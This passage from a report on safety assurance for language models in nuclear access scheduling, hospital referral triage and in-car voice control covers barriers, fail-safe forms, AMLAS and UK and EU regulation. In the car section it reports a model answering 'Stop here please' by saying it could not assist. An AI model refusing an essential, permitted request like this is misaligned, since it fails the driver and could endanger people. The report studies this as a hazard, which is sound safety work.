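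The dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for safety, stays accountable for a system it buys from a supplier, and ONR expects it to understand how the product can fail. ONR also notes that the nuclear sector currently has limited expertise of this kind, and that suppliers may resist handing over evidence to protect their intellectual property. A language model could make that evidence harder to get, because the supplier of a scheduling tool may itself rent the model from another company, in which case neither the supplier nor the site can examine how the model was trained.

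Revalidation means repeating some or all of the assurance work after a change. ONR doesn't think every change requires full revalidation, and proposes an impact assessment to decide how much to repeat. Somebody has to notice the change first, and it may have nothing to do with the software. EPRI gives the example of a department renamed from Mechanical Maintenance B to Valve Maintenance One, which could cause condition-report software to make wrong predictions. Renumbering a corridor on an access schedule might have the same effect. ONR would also require a new assessment if a site wanted to use an approved system for a different job.

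ONR sees trials and early operation as a way to collect evidence, as long as the system can "fail safely". A site would begin with strict controls and relax those that prove unnecessary. For an access schedule, failing safely usually means keeping the room closed, so the design has to ensure that the room stays closed when the model's output is missing or unclear.

### The research that ONR commissioned

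ONR also commissioned two reports from Adelard, which it lists as research from April 2026. According to ONR's summary, research has so far not identified suitable ways to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences. The research also found that AI could work in a wide range of nuclear applications if sites combined it with other technology. ONR now sees indications that a suitable architecture may allow an adequate demonstration of safety in some applications.

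These statements are compatible because designers can sometimes arrange the rest of the system so that less depends on the AI component. ONR makes the suggestion cautiously and doesn't name the applications it has in mind.

Adelard proposes a way to judge how much depends on the AI. It rates the risk by the effect of a failure on safety functions and by how easily monitoring equipment or people would detect that failure:

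| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failures | Low | Medium | High |

Undetectable failures include answers that are plausible but wrong. Adelard devised the ratings for control systems, and they leave out how often failures happen because that can be hard to estimate for AI. The distinction between detectable and undetectable failures still applies well to an access schedule. A schedule that wrongly shows a room as open looks as plausible as a correct one, and it could send people into a high radiation field. Unless something else checks it, the schedule belongs in the bottom right-hand corner of the table.

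A site can't do much about how dangerous the radiation is, but it can make wrong schedules easier to detect. One of Adelard's suggested designs pairs a complex AI system with a simpler set of rules that can veto its decisions and leave the plant in a safe state. But Adelard expects progress to be slow. It thinks the nuclear industry is early in the first of three phases, and the last, which covers more complex AI systems, could take up to ten years.

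### When radiography moves to another night

Suppose a site plans to radiograph a weld in Room 214 on Tuesday night. Radiographers place a strong radioactive source on one side of the weld and film on the other, so nobody else may be nearby while the source is out of its shielded container. The schedule therefore closes Room 214, the rooms on either side and the room above. On Tuesday evening, the outgoing shift leaves a handover note: "Source late. RT on 214 weld now Thurs nights. Scaffs can have 214 back tonight."

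The example is invented, but the work is realistic. The model has to move four room closures from Tuesday to Thursday, find and reschedule the crews booked into those rooms on Thursday night, and make sure that someone cancels their permits. It can let the scaffolders into Room 214 tonight only if the room's latest radiation survey is still valid.

Some of these updates are more dangerous to get wrong than others. If the model fails to reopen the rooms on Tuesday, the scaffolders lose a shift, but if it fails to close them on Thursday, someone may work beside an exposed source. A count of all scheduling errors would give both failures the same weight.

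| Error | How it could happen | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed change | The model doesn't link "RT" to radiography and leaves the job on Tuesday | All four rooms are open on Thursday night |
| Wrong area | It closes Room 214 but not the room above | Painters work directly over the source |
| Wrong hours | It closes the rooms until midnight, although the night shift ends at 6am | A crew enters at 1am |
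| Stale survey | It relies on Monday's survey, although a crew has since flushed a contaminated pipe in Room 214 | The scaffolders work in an unknown dose rate |
| Conflicting jobs | It moves the painters to Wednesday, when another crew is due to remove shielding next door | Two jobs that are safe separately become dangerous together |
| Incomplete update | It moves the closures but not the permits | A crew holds a permit for a closed room |

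Only the missed change comes purely from misreading the note. The other errors depend on facts missing from the note, such as the layout of the building, the hours of a shift or the date of the last survey. A model that reads notes perfectly could still make these errors, so a test of how well it understands notes would miss most of the hazards.

The 2009 accident at Beznau involved an out-of-date radiation survey and conflicting jobs. The radiation protection worker's measurements in the chamber stopped being accurate when the rescheduled removal of the guide tubes began.

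### What stands behind the schedule

Several safeguards are usually in place to protect workers if a schedule is wrong. One is the permit to work, a written authorisation for a particular crew to do a particular job at a stated place and time. It lists the precautions, and whoever issues it may notice a conflict with another job. Radiation protection staff survey rooms before work starts. Radiographers put up barriers and search the area before they expose the source.

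An interlock physically prevents a dangerous combination, for instance by keeping a door locked while the dose rate behind it is high. Permanent radiography bays can have one, but an ordinary plant room that radiographers use for one night may not. The last barrier is a dosimeter that sounds an alarm when the dose rate or the accumulated dose passes a set level. By then the exposure has begun, and the worker has to hear the right alarm and leave, which was a problem at Beznau.

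Some of these barriers may rely on the schedule too. If the model leaves the radiography on Tuesday, a permit office that checks the schedule for conflicts will find none on Thursday. Radiation protection staff who plan their rounds from the schedule won't expect the source that day either. The model's error would then make both checks fail, which is a common-cause failure. A dosimeter doesn't have this weakness because it measures the radiation directly.

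Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site makes 2,000 changes to its access schedule each year and that the model gets one in 200 dangerously wrong. That is ten dangerous errors a year. If the permit office and the radiation protection staff together catch 90% of them, one a year remains. If dosimeters prevent a serious exposure in 90% of the remaining cases, the site can expect one serious exposure every ten years. Adding an independent interlock that also stops 90% could reduce that to one every 100 years.

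The table shows what happens when the barriers are weaker. The last two columns give the maximum rate of dangerous model errors that would keep serious exposures to one in 100 years, and the number of changes the model would have to process without a dangerous error to support that rate with 95% confidence.

| Barriers behind the schedule | Serious exposures if one change in 200 is dangerously wrong | Error rate needed | Error-free changes needed |
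|---|---|---|---|
| Permit and survey stopping 90% between them, then an interlock and a dosimeter stopping 90% each | One in 100 years | 1 in 200 | 598 |
| The same without the interlock | One in 10 years | 1 in 2,000 | about 6,000 |
| No interlock, and permit and survey stop only 75% between them because they rely on the schedule | One in 4 years | 1 in 5,000 | about 15,000 |
| Dosimeter only | One a year | 1 in 20,000 | about 60,000 |
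| None | Ten a year | 1 in 200,000 | about 600,000 |

The site could collect enough changes in under four months with all four barriers, but would need 300 years with none of them. Both figures are optimistic because successive changes to a schedule are not independent. If the schedule is the only barrier, the safety case must therefore include a claim about the model that no practical test could support.

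The first row also requires the site to show that the barriers stop as many errors as assumed in that row, including the errors this model tends to make. The site also has to keep the barriers separate after it deploys the model. If managers later ask the same model to draft the permits, one misreading could put the same wrong date in both the schedule and the permit. The permit office would still check every job, but it would be much less likely to catch the error.

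### Writing the schedule or filling in a form

The simplest way to use a language model here is to give it the old schedule and the handover note and ask for a new schedule. The model could then change any line, including lines about jobs that the note doesn't mention. Ordinary software can list the differences between the two schedules for a person to check. It can't identify lines that the model should have changed but didn't, so a room could stay open on Thursday when it should be closed.

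In a safer design, the model only fills in a short form with the job, the room, the new date and the shift. An ordinary program with fixed rules then updates the schedule. It lets a crew into a room only if all of these conditions hold:

1. No closure of the room overlaps with the crew's working time.
2. Someone has surveyed the room since the last job that could have changed its dose rate.
3. A valid permit names the crew, the room and the time.
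4. A person has confirmed any change from a handover note that affects the room.

If any of this information is missing, the program refuses access.

This removes several of the errors in the table. The program takes the neighbouring rooms from a map of the site and the hours of the night shift from a list, so the model doesn't have to supply them. It rejects Monday's survey if the program's records show that a crew flushed the pipe on Tuesday. It can also look up where the weld is and reject the form if the model has written Room 241 instead of 214.

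Refusing access by default doesn't solve the problem of the missed change. If the model overlooks the move to Thursday, the program has no closure for that night, and a crew with a recent survey and a valid permit meets all four conditions. The site also has to block the dangerous job by default. It could require that the source stay in its store until the program finds a closure matching the radiographers' permit. On Thursday night, the schedule would still show the radiography on Tuesday, so the radiographers couldn't collect the source. The site would lose a night's work, but nobody would be exposed to radiation.

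Conflicting jobs are harder because the program can block only the combinations that engineers have listed. At Beznau, a rule linking the guide tubes to the chamber below would have stopped the entry if the planners had entered the new time. Engineers can at least read the list, argue about it and add to it after a near miss. A trained model has no such list to inspect, which is one reason Adelard finds hazard analysis of AI so difficult.

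The most worrying errors left are well-formed but wrong, such as the right room on the wrong Thursday. EPRI's warning about forms with many fields applies here. If the model gets each of four fields right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 4% of forms would contain at least one wrong field, or about 79 of 2,000 forms a year. The program would reject some of these, such as those with the wrong room, but might accept a plausible wrong date. The fourth condition therefore requires a person to confirm the change. Comparing a three-sentence note with four fields takes seconds, so a busy supervisor is more likely to do it properly than to check a whole schedule.

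The form and the rules would make many of the model's failures detectable, which lowers their risk from high to medium in Adelard's table. The site would still have to test the model on its own notes. Al Rashdan and colleagues listed structuring text, which presumably includes this kind of form-filling, among the functions not yet ready for use. Models have improved since 2024, but handover notes full of local abbreviations are still hard for them.

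A strict program also causes problems. If it wrongly refuses 5% of the 2,000 changes, a supervisor has about two a week to sort out. At 30%, there are more than 11 a week, and crews locked out of rooms will press for a quick way to override the program. Adelard warns that frequent false alarms can put operators under stress and undermine confidence in a system. The site should therefore count overrides and find out why people needed them, because the program no longer works as a barrier if staff override it every day.

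ONR expects dutyholders to compare AI with the alternatives. A simple alternative here is for the outgoing shift to choose the job and its new date from a menu instead of writing a note. The same program could then apply the same rules without a language model. This would take a minute or two per change and eliminate the model's reading errors, although people can also choose the wrong date. A language model would still be useful for reading notes from contractors who have no access to the menu, or for comparing each night's free-text notes with the menu entries to find changes that somebody forgot to enter. If the model missed one of these forgotten changes, the site would be no worse off than without a model, as long as staff hadn't come to rely on it.

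## How requirements rise with the stakes

A model that only looks for forgotten changes in a nuclear site's access schedule needs much less supporting evidence than one that decides which rooms to open, even if both run on the same software. The requirements therefore have to depend on how the model is used. Habli and colleagues count this principle, risk proportionality, among the long-established safety practices that should carry over to AI.

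### One task in three settings

Sorting incoming requests is one of the simplest processing roles. At an office building's helpdesk, someone passes messages about broken lights and cold meeting rooms to the electrician, the plumber or the cleaners. At a hospital, the requests are referral letters, and at a nuclear site, they come from crews who want to enter a radiation-controlled area.

A language model could attempt all three tasks with similar instructions. The table lists proposed evidence, proportionate to the stakes, for each of the six claims in a safety case. The entries are judgments, not a published standard.

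| Claim | Building helpdesk | Specialist referrals | Radiation-controlled area |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation has described the role | A conversation with the helpdesk staff | Several days watching triage nurses, including their calls to GPs | Observation of planners, permit staff, radiation protection and shift handovers |
| It knows and has ranked the hazards | A short list, such as gas, fire and people stuck in lifts | Clinicians mark which wrong grades would be dangerous | Systematic analysis of every field and combination of jobs, with outside review |
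| Dangerous errors stay below a bound | A spot check of 50 requests | A miss rate under 1% on the hospital's own urgent letters | A bound that fits the barriers, such as one change in 200 behind four of them |
| Independent checks catch the rest | Complaints, and a keyword rule for the short list | Rules for named red flags, audits of the routine queue, outcome checks | Barriers that don't use the schedule, and refusal by default |
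| Reviewers can do their job | Somebody answers the phone | Protected reading time and a catch rate measured with planted errors | A person confirms each change against its source, and practises without the model |
| The argument survives change | A second spot check after an update | A rerun of the letter archive and a short period of shadow running | An impact assessment before any change to the model, the site map or the job names |

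A model that handles fifty helpdesk requests without a mistake could still have an error rate of nearly 6%. That rate is tolerable for reports of broken lights, because people will write again if the lights aren't fixed, but not for reports of a gas smell. In a half-hour conversation, the helpdesk staff could probably recall the last time someone reported one by email. Supporting the first two claims takes little work in a low-stakes setting, and it is how an organisation finds out whether the stakes really are low.

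The nuclear column differs from the hospital column in more than the amount of testing. With four barriers in place, the site's test needs about 600 cases, roughly as many as the hospital's if the hospital allows for two misses. As the stakes rise further, testing the model is no longer enough, and the effort has to go into limiting the harm a wrong answer can cause.

### What moves a use up the scale

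The severity of the worst plausible outcome is the most obvious factor, but it can be misleading on its own. For example, a document search tool in a nuclear power station may be less dangerous than a helpdesk tool that handles gas leaks.

Requirements also depend on whether a mistake can be reversed. A helpdesk can redirect a misrouted request without harm. A hospital that finds a mistake can bring an appointment forward, but it can't reverse a tumour's growth during the delay, and nobody can undo a radiation dose.

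The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more errors it causes. Suppose an update raises a referral model's miss rate from 1% to 5%, and the first late diagnosis comes to light after 13 weeks. In the invented hospital with 2,500 urgent referrals a year, about 625 urgent letters would have arrived by then, and the model would have missed about 31 of them instead of six. A similar fault in a helpdesk model would come to light sooner, because an electrician who received a plumbing job would send it back the same day.

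The barriers that remain behind the model also count, but only if they work independently of it. Clegg and colleagues apply similar reasoning to omissions. If the model could omit information in only a few situations, the safety case can rest on an argument that exposure is low. If omissions could occur in many situations, it needs an argument that none of them would contribute to a known hazard, which requires a trustworthy way of detecting them.

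The last factor is the model's authority to act. It may suggest an answer, act unless somebody objects, or act alone. Acting unless somebody objects is close to acting alone if staff are too busy to object. Sivanathan and colleagues conclude that there is not yet evidence of safety for patients who describe their own symptoms with little or no clinician involvement. Zhou and Li write that their results don't support letting any of the models they tested triage patients autonomously, and that even claims about saving work need a trial on live cases first.

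An organisation can't do much about the severity or reversibility of an error, which depend on what the model is used for. It can use audits to detect errors sooner, add barriers, and give the model less authority. These changes are often cheaper than collecting thousands more test cases.

### How a small tool becomes a critical one

In one hypothetical case, a hospital buys a model to write one-line summaries of referral letters so that clerks can file them under the right specialty. A mistake wastes a few minutes of a clerk's time, and the hospital approves the tool after a spot check.

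In spring the clerks notice that the summaries often mention red-flag symptoms, and they start putting the letters with such summaries on top of the nurse's pile. This helps, because she now starts with the letters most likely to be urgent. In summer her colleague leaves and is not replaced. By autumn she is three weeks behind with the letters at the bottom. If a summary leaves out a patient's weight loss, his letter now waits three weeks because of a tool that nobody approved for triage.

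The software hasn't changed, so a procedure that requires a new assessment only after an update would miss all of this. Each step was reasonable at the time, and the first probably made patients safer. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in 2023, advises manufacturers to define a model's intended use and limits at the start, so that nobody extends its function unsafely. The definition helps only if someone checks it against what staff are doing.

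The hospital can check whether the filing tool has become a triage tool by switching it off for a day, with extra staff on hand. If filing slows down, it is still a filing tool. If the nurse no longer knows which letters to read first, it has become a triage tool and needs the evidence in the middle column of the table. The hospital can also count how often staff open the original letter, since a falling count suggests that they have begun to rely on the summary.

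### AMLAS

Once an organisation knows how much evidence it needs, it has to organise that evidence into an argument. For software that learns from data, York researchers developed a method called AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, which look like this for a purpose-built referral model:

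1. **Scoping.** The team describes the whole service and works out which of its safety requirements fall on the model. If a nurse also reads every letter, the model carries less of the burden, but the team has to allow for automation bias.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns "don't leave urgent patients in the routine queue" into something measurable, such as a maximum miss rate. It also sets requirements for robustness, so that the model copes with every practice's letter template.
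3. **Data.** The team specifies what data it needs and collects three separate sets, for developing the model, for testing it during development, and for verifying it at the end.
4. **Learning.** Developers choose and train a model, record why they made each choice, and test it on the second set.
5. **Verification.** People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on the third set, which the developers have never seen.
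6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model, tests it in realistic scenarios and checks that its earlier assumptions hold in use. It repeats this stage for every update.

Each stage has a template that links a claim to its evidence, and the completed templates form the model's safety case.

The guidance describes a kidney failure project in which 93.6% of the training data came from men, although doctors would use the model for women too. In another project, a model's errors fell by 30% when the developers replaced a majority vote of three eye specialists with answers that the same three had agreed on after discussion. A hospital that scores a triage model against majority votes taken without discussion may therefore misjudge it.

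Under AMLAS, verification should also be more independent the more critical the model is. A colleague with fresh data may be enough to test a minor tool, but a critical one may need testers from another organisation.

The dangerous error in triage is marking an urgent case as routine. In one test, a model for diagnosing eye disease made this error 13 times, while one of the eight specialists it was compared with made it 20 times. Because performance can vary considerably between people, Hawkins and colleagues warn that there may be no single human standard to beat.

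The method *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* covers only the model, and it focuses mainly on software trained on labelled examples before use. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's web page on the method links to case studies on detecting wildfires from a satellite, emergency braking for pedestrians and treating sepsis, none of which uses a language model.

### The BIG argument

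The rest of the system also needs an argument. York's SACE method covers a system and its surroundings. According to the Lloyd's Register Foundation, it has eight stages and sits above AMLAS. The 2025 BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument combines SACE and AMLAS with an ethical argument.

Its ethical part covers who benefits and who bears the risk. Faster triage helps most patients, but the cases it misses may mainly be people whose GPs write short letters or whose symptoms are unusual. The hospital has to justify that distribution, and no group should bear risk without benefiting.

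The next part covers the safety of the whole system. The team identifies hazards and derives requirements from them, both for conditions the designers planned for and for those they didn't. For example, a handwritten letter might be outside the planned conditions, but the service still has to handle it safely. The team also has to study how people work in practice. Habli and colleagues describe intensive care nurses who should have a written prescription before giving a drug but sometimes act on a doctor's spoken instruction in an emergency. Software that refused to proceed without the prescription would block this sensible adjustment.

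Below this, one part covers purpose-built models and another covers general-purpose models. AMLAS supplies the first. Its value is clearest in the sepsis example, where the hazard was a sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. Clinicians made such changes in 3% of cases, and the first version of the model recommended them in 35%. The developers retrained the model with a penalty for sudden changes, which reduced the figure to 8%.

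### When the model is bought in

A hospital that rents a language model can't retrain it like that, and usually doesn't know what the supplier trained it on. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes upstream safety, which concerns the model itself (for example, whether it would explain how to make a bomb), from downstream safety, which concerns a system in its place of use. Even excellent upstream evidence from the supplier may not show whether the model notices weight loss in a referral letter.

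Habli and colleagues allow both parts of the BIG argument to apply to one system, one to the general-purpose model and the other to the specific use built on it. They acknowledge that safety arguments for general-purpose models are at an early stage and have not yet had independent scrutiny. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, add that the way companies develop such models can be more complex than the established methods were designed to handle.

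Most of AMLAS can still be adapted. Scoping, requirements and deployment carry over almost unchanged. For the data stage, the hospital can apply the same standards to the material it supplies, such as example letters in the prompt or local guidelines that the software looks up. This matters because an out-of-date guideline can make a good model give bad advice. The learning stage becomes a record of which models and prompts the hospital tried and why it chose the ones it uses.

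The hospital then has to rely more on verification, because it has little evidence about how the supplier made the model. This is another reason to keep a set of letters that nobody uses when writing prompts. The contract should fix the model's version and give the hospital enough notice of a change to test the replacement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare (2026)*, a review of models that check other models, recommends audit logs, version tracking, monitoring for drift and periodic revalidation, all of which a triage model also needs.

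NHS Digital wants the manufacturer and the hospital to agree who monitors the model and who manages changes. A rented model may involve a third party, and each party could assume that another is monitoring the model for a decline in performance.

These requirements make a bought-in model cost more than its licence fee, because the hospital also has to fund a safety case. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy warned in May 2026 that using generative AI may be more like building custom software than using a program from a vendor, and that a use that worked well in a prototype may not be viable.

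### Gaps in a safety argument for a car

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, June 2026) shows how much such an argument can establish. It examines an open-source system that lets a driver control a car by voice. Speech recognition software transcribes the command, and a language model picks a script for the car to run. The researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop with each of four models, and drafted a safety argument about one hazardous event, delayed steering.

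When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. Suppliers train models to refuse harmful requests, and that training may have led the model to refuse an essential one. In another test, the driver asked to slow down and move right, but the speech software produced an empty line. Claude Opus 4.5 still chose a script for moving left.

Delays were also a problem. The fastest model took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to action, and the slowest once took 105 seconds. The researchers compared the models' chosen scripts with those of a simple keyword program, which itself answered "Please speed up" with a lane change, so they didn't measure how often the models were right. The test was meant to show that failures are possible, and thirty commands are too few to show how common they are.

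Newer models may well be faster and refuse less often, but the draft argument would still have several gaps. The carmaker can't inspect the training that led to the refusal. The argument relies on a monitor to catch bad commands, but Feakins and colleagues found it unclear how one would work. The relevant industry standard has only a few short sections on making a model's behaviour match human intentions.

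A referral service can tolerate a delay of 105 seconds, but it has to plan for refusals, for instance by sending any letter without a valid grade straight to a nurse. A nuclear site can keep the room closed, but a car has no equally safe default, because stopping in the fast lane is also dangerous.

### What binds a hospital

AMLAS and the BIG argument are voluntary, but England has two mandatory clinical risk standards. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it. NHS England publishes both under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Each requires a hazard log, a clinical safety case and a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in risk management. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so a hospital that starts now should check for new editions.

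Neither standard sets a maximum miss rate for triage, so the hospital has to propose one and defend it. Following NHS Digital's guidance on AMLAS doesn't amount to compliance with either standard, because the guidance doesn't cover them.

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also apply if the manufacturer intends the software for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. They probably cover a tool that decides how soon a patient sees a specialist, but not one that files letters by specialty. Under these rules, manufacturers have been able to certify much software themselves, as the lowest class of device. The regulator, the MHRA, has proposed higher classes that require outside assessment. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use.

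The device rules depend on what the manufacturer intends, so they work poorly when staff extend a tool's use themselves. In the filing example, the manufacturer never intended the tool for triage, so the hospital's own duties under DCB0160 are more likely than the device rules to protect patients.

US law is similar in one respect. Congress has exempted some software that advises clinicians from device rules, but only if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A model would not qualify if nobody read its routine grades.

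### What binds a nuclear site

The licensed operator of a British nuclear site is the dutyholder and can't pass legal responsibility to a software supplier. The licence conditions require it to produce safety cases and to control modifications according to their safety significance, so the regime already includes graded requirements.

The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017 require employers to restrict workers' exposure as far as is reasonably practicable, first with engineered controls and safety features, then with systems of work. An access schedule is a system of work, so a more accurate scheduling model doesn't justify leaving out an interlock that the site could reasonably fit. The regulations also set an annual dose limit for workers, normally 20 millisieverts, which applies whatever the cost of meeting it.

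The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died under a roadway that his employer had not shored up. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it. Under this test, known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a defendant in a prosecution has to prove that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more.

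At the invented site, for example, an interlock reduces serious exposures from one every 10 years to one every 100, so it would prevent 1.8 of them over 20 years. If the site values preventing one at £500,000, the benefit is £900,000. The law sets no fixed ratio for gross disproportion, but if the site uses a factor of three, it has to fit the interlock unless that costs more than £2.7 million.

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, published jointly by the UK, US and Canadian nuclear regulators in September 2024, recommends building on existing safety engineering and paying attention to human factors, system design, the AI's whole life cycle and the safety case. Its principles aren't binding, but a licensee that ignored them could expect its regulator to ask why.

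### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act identifies high-risk systems through a list of uses and products instead of case-by-case judgment. Providers of these systems have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, design their systems to keep logs and make human oversight possible, including by helping overseers stay aware of automation bias. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to The National Law Review, postponed these duties.

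| Use | Is it high-risk? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patient triage | Yes, the Act lists it by name | 2 December 2027 |
| Referral triage | Not by name, but usually yes, as a medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Access to a nuclear area | Possibly, if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity | 2 December 2027 |

The second row could change because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices into a group of products that most of these duties don't apply to directly. A referral system could also fall under the earlier date if a public authority uses it to decide whether patients are eligible for care at all, because the Act lists that use separately.

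The third row is harder to settle. An access schedule at a working power station arguably protects people's health and safety directly, which is part of how the AI Act describes a safety component. A waste store may be just as dangerous for a crew, but it supplies no electricity and so seems to fall outside the wording. If it does, the site's radiation protection duties still apply, but the Act's extra duties don't.

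The Act addresses drift in how a system is used by placing the duties of a provider on any organisation that changes the system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An EU hospital that knowingly turned its filing tool into a triage tool could legally be in the manufacturer's position without knowing the model as well as the manufacturer does.

### Whether the demands do more harm than good

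People who want to deploy these tools can object that such requirements keep in place a process that already harms patients, as untriaged referrals did at the Southern Trust. The process that left those letters unread never needed a safety case. If a hospital spends a year proving that its model misses under 1% of urgent letters, patients remain exposed to the existing process's failures during that year.

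The usual reply is that the law already allows for the risks a precaution can create. ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) requires weighing a precaution against its cost, and a precaution does not reduce risk if it leaves more patients at risk while they wait. The medical device rules require a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to patients. Care providers in England must do all that is reasonably practicable to mitigate risks to patients, including those of the present service.

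The reply works only if somebody compares realistic alternatives. Suppose that the invented hospital's nurse gets through 90% of the letters and misses 2% of the urgent ones she reads, while the other 10% go unread for months. A model is available that misses 5% of urgent letters. If the unread letters resemble the rest, the yearly results look like this:

| Arrangement | Urgent patients missed or left unread |
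|---|---|
| The present service | 295 |
| The model replaces the nurse | 125 |
| The nurse continues, and the model grades the letters she can't reach | about 58 |
| Staff read every letter | 50 |

The objection is correct that a model far short of the 1% standard could more than halve the harm, but the hospital would do better to keep the nurse and give the model only the letters she leaves unread. That would save 67 more patients a year from delay than replacing her would, and under ALARP the hospital would need a very good reason not to do it. The hospital would also have to explain why it couldn't find the 250 hours a year needed to read the remaining 5,000 letters.

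The hospital can collect the evidence for this limited use in about nine days, the time it takes to receive 59 urgent letters. If the model misses none of them, that is enough to show a miss rate under 5%. An archive of graded letters, if the hospital has one, would make the test faster. A modest standard is proportionate when the alternative is that nobody reads the letter. The approval should state that it covers only letters no one would otherwise read in time, and it should have an expiry date, because managers may be tempted to let the share of letters that staff don't read grow once the model is handling them.

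A hospital can apply ALARP without comparing the model's risks with those of its present service. A new model comes with test results and a hazard log, while the harm from unread letters often goes uncounted until an inquiry. A hospital that asks for a safety case for the model should therefore estimate the misses and delays of its present service by the same methods. Otherwise the present service will look safer only because its failures haven't been measured.

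The objection is much weaker at a nuclear site. When a scheduler falls behind, the rooms stay closed, which usually costs the site money rather than endangering anyone. The site can plan a manual procedure for exceptions, such as a leak that needs a quick repair. It can therefore wait for the evidence more safely than a hospital with a backlog of unread letters can.
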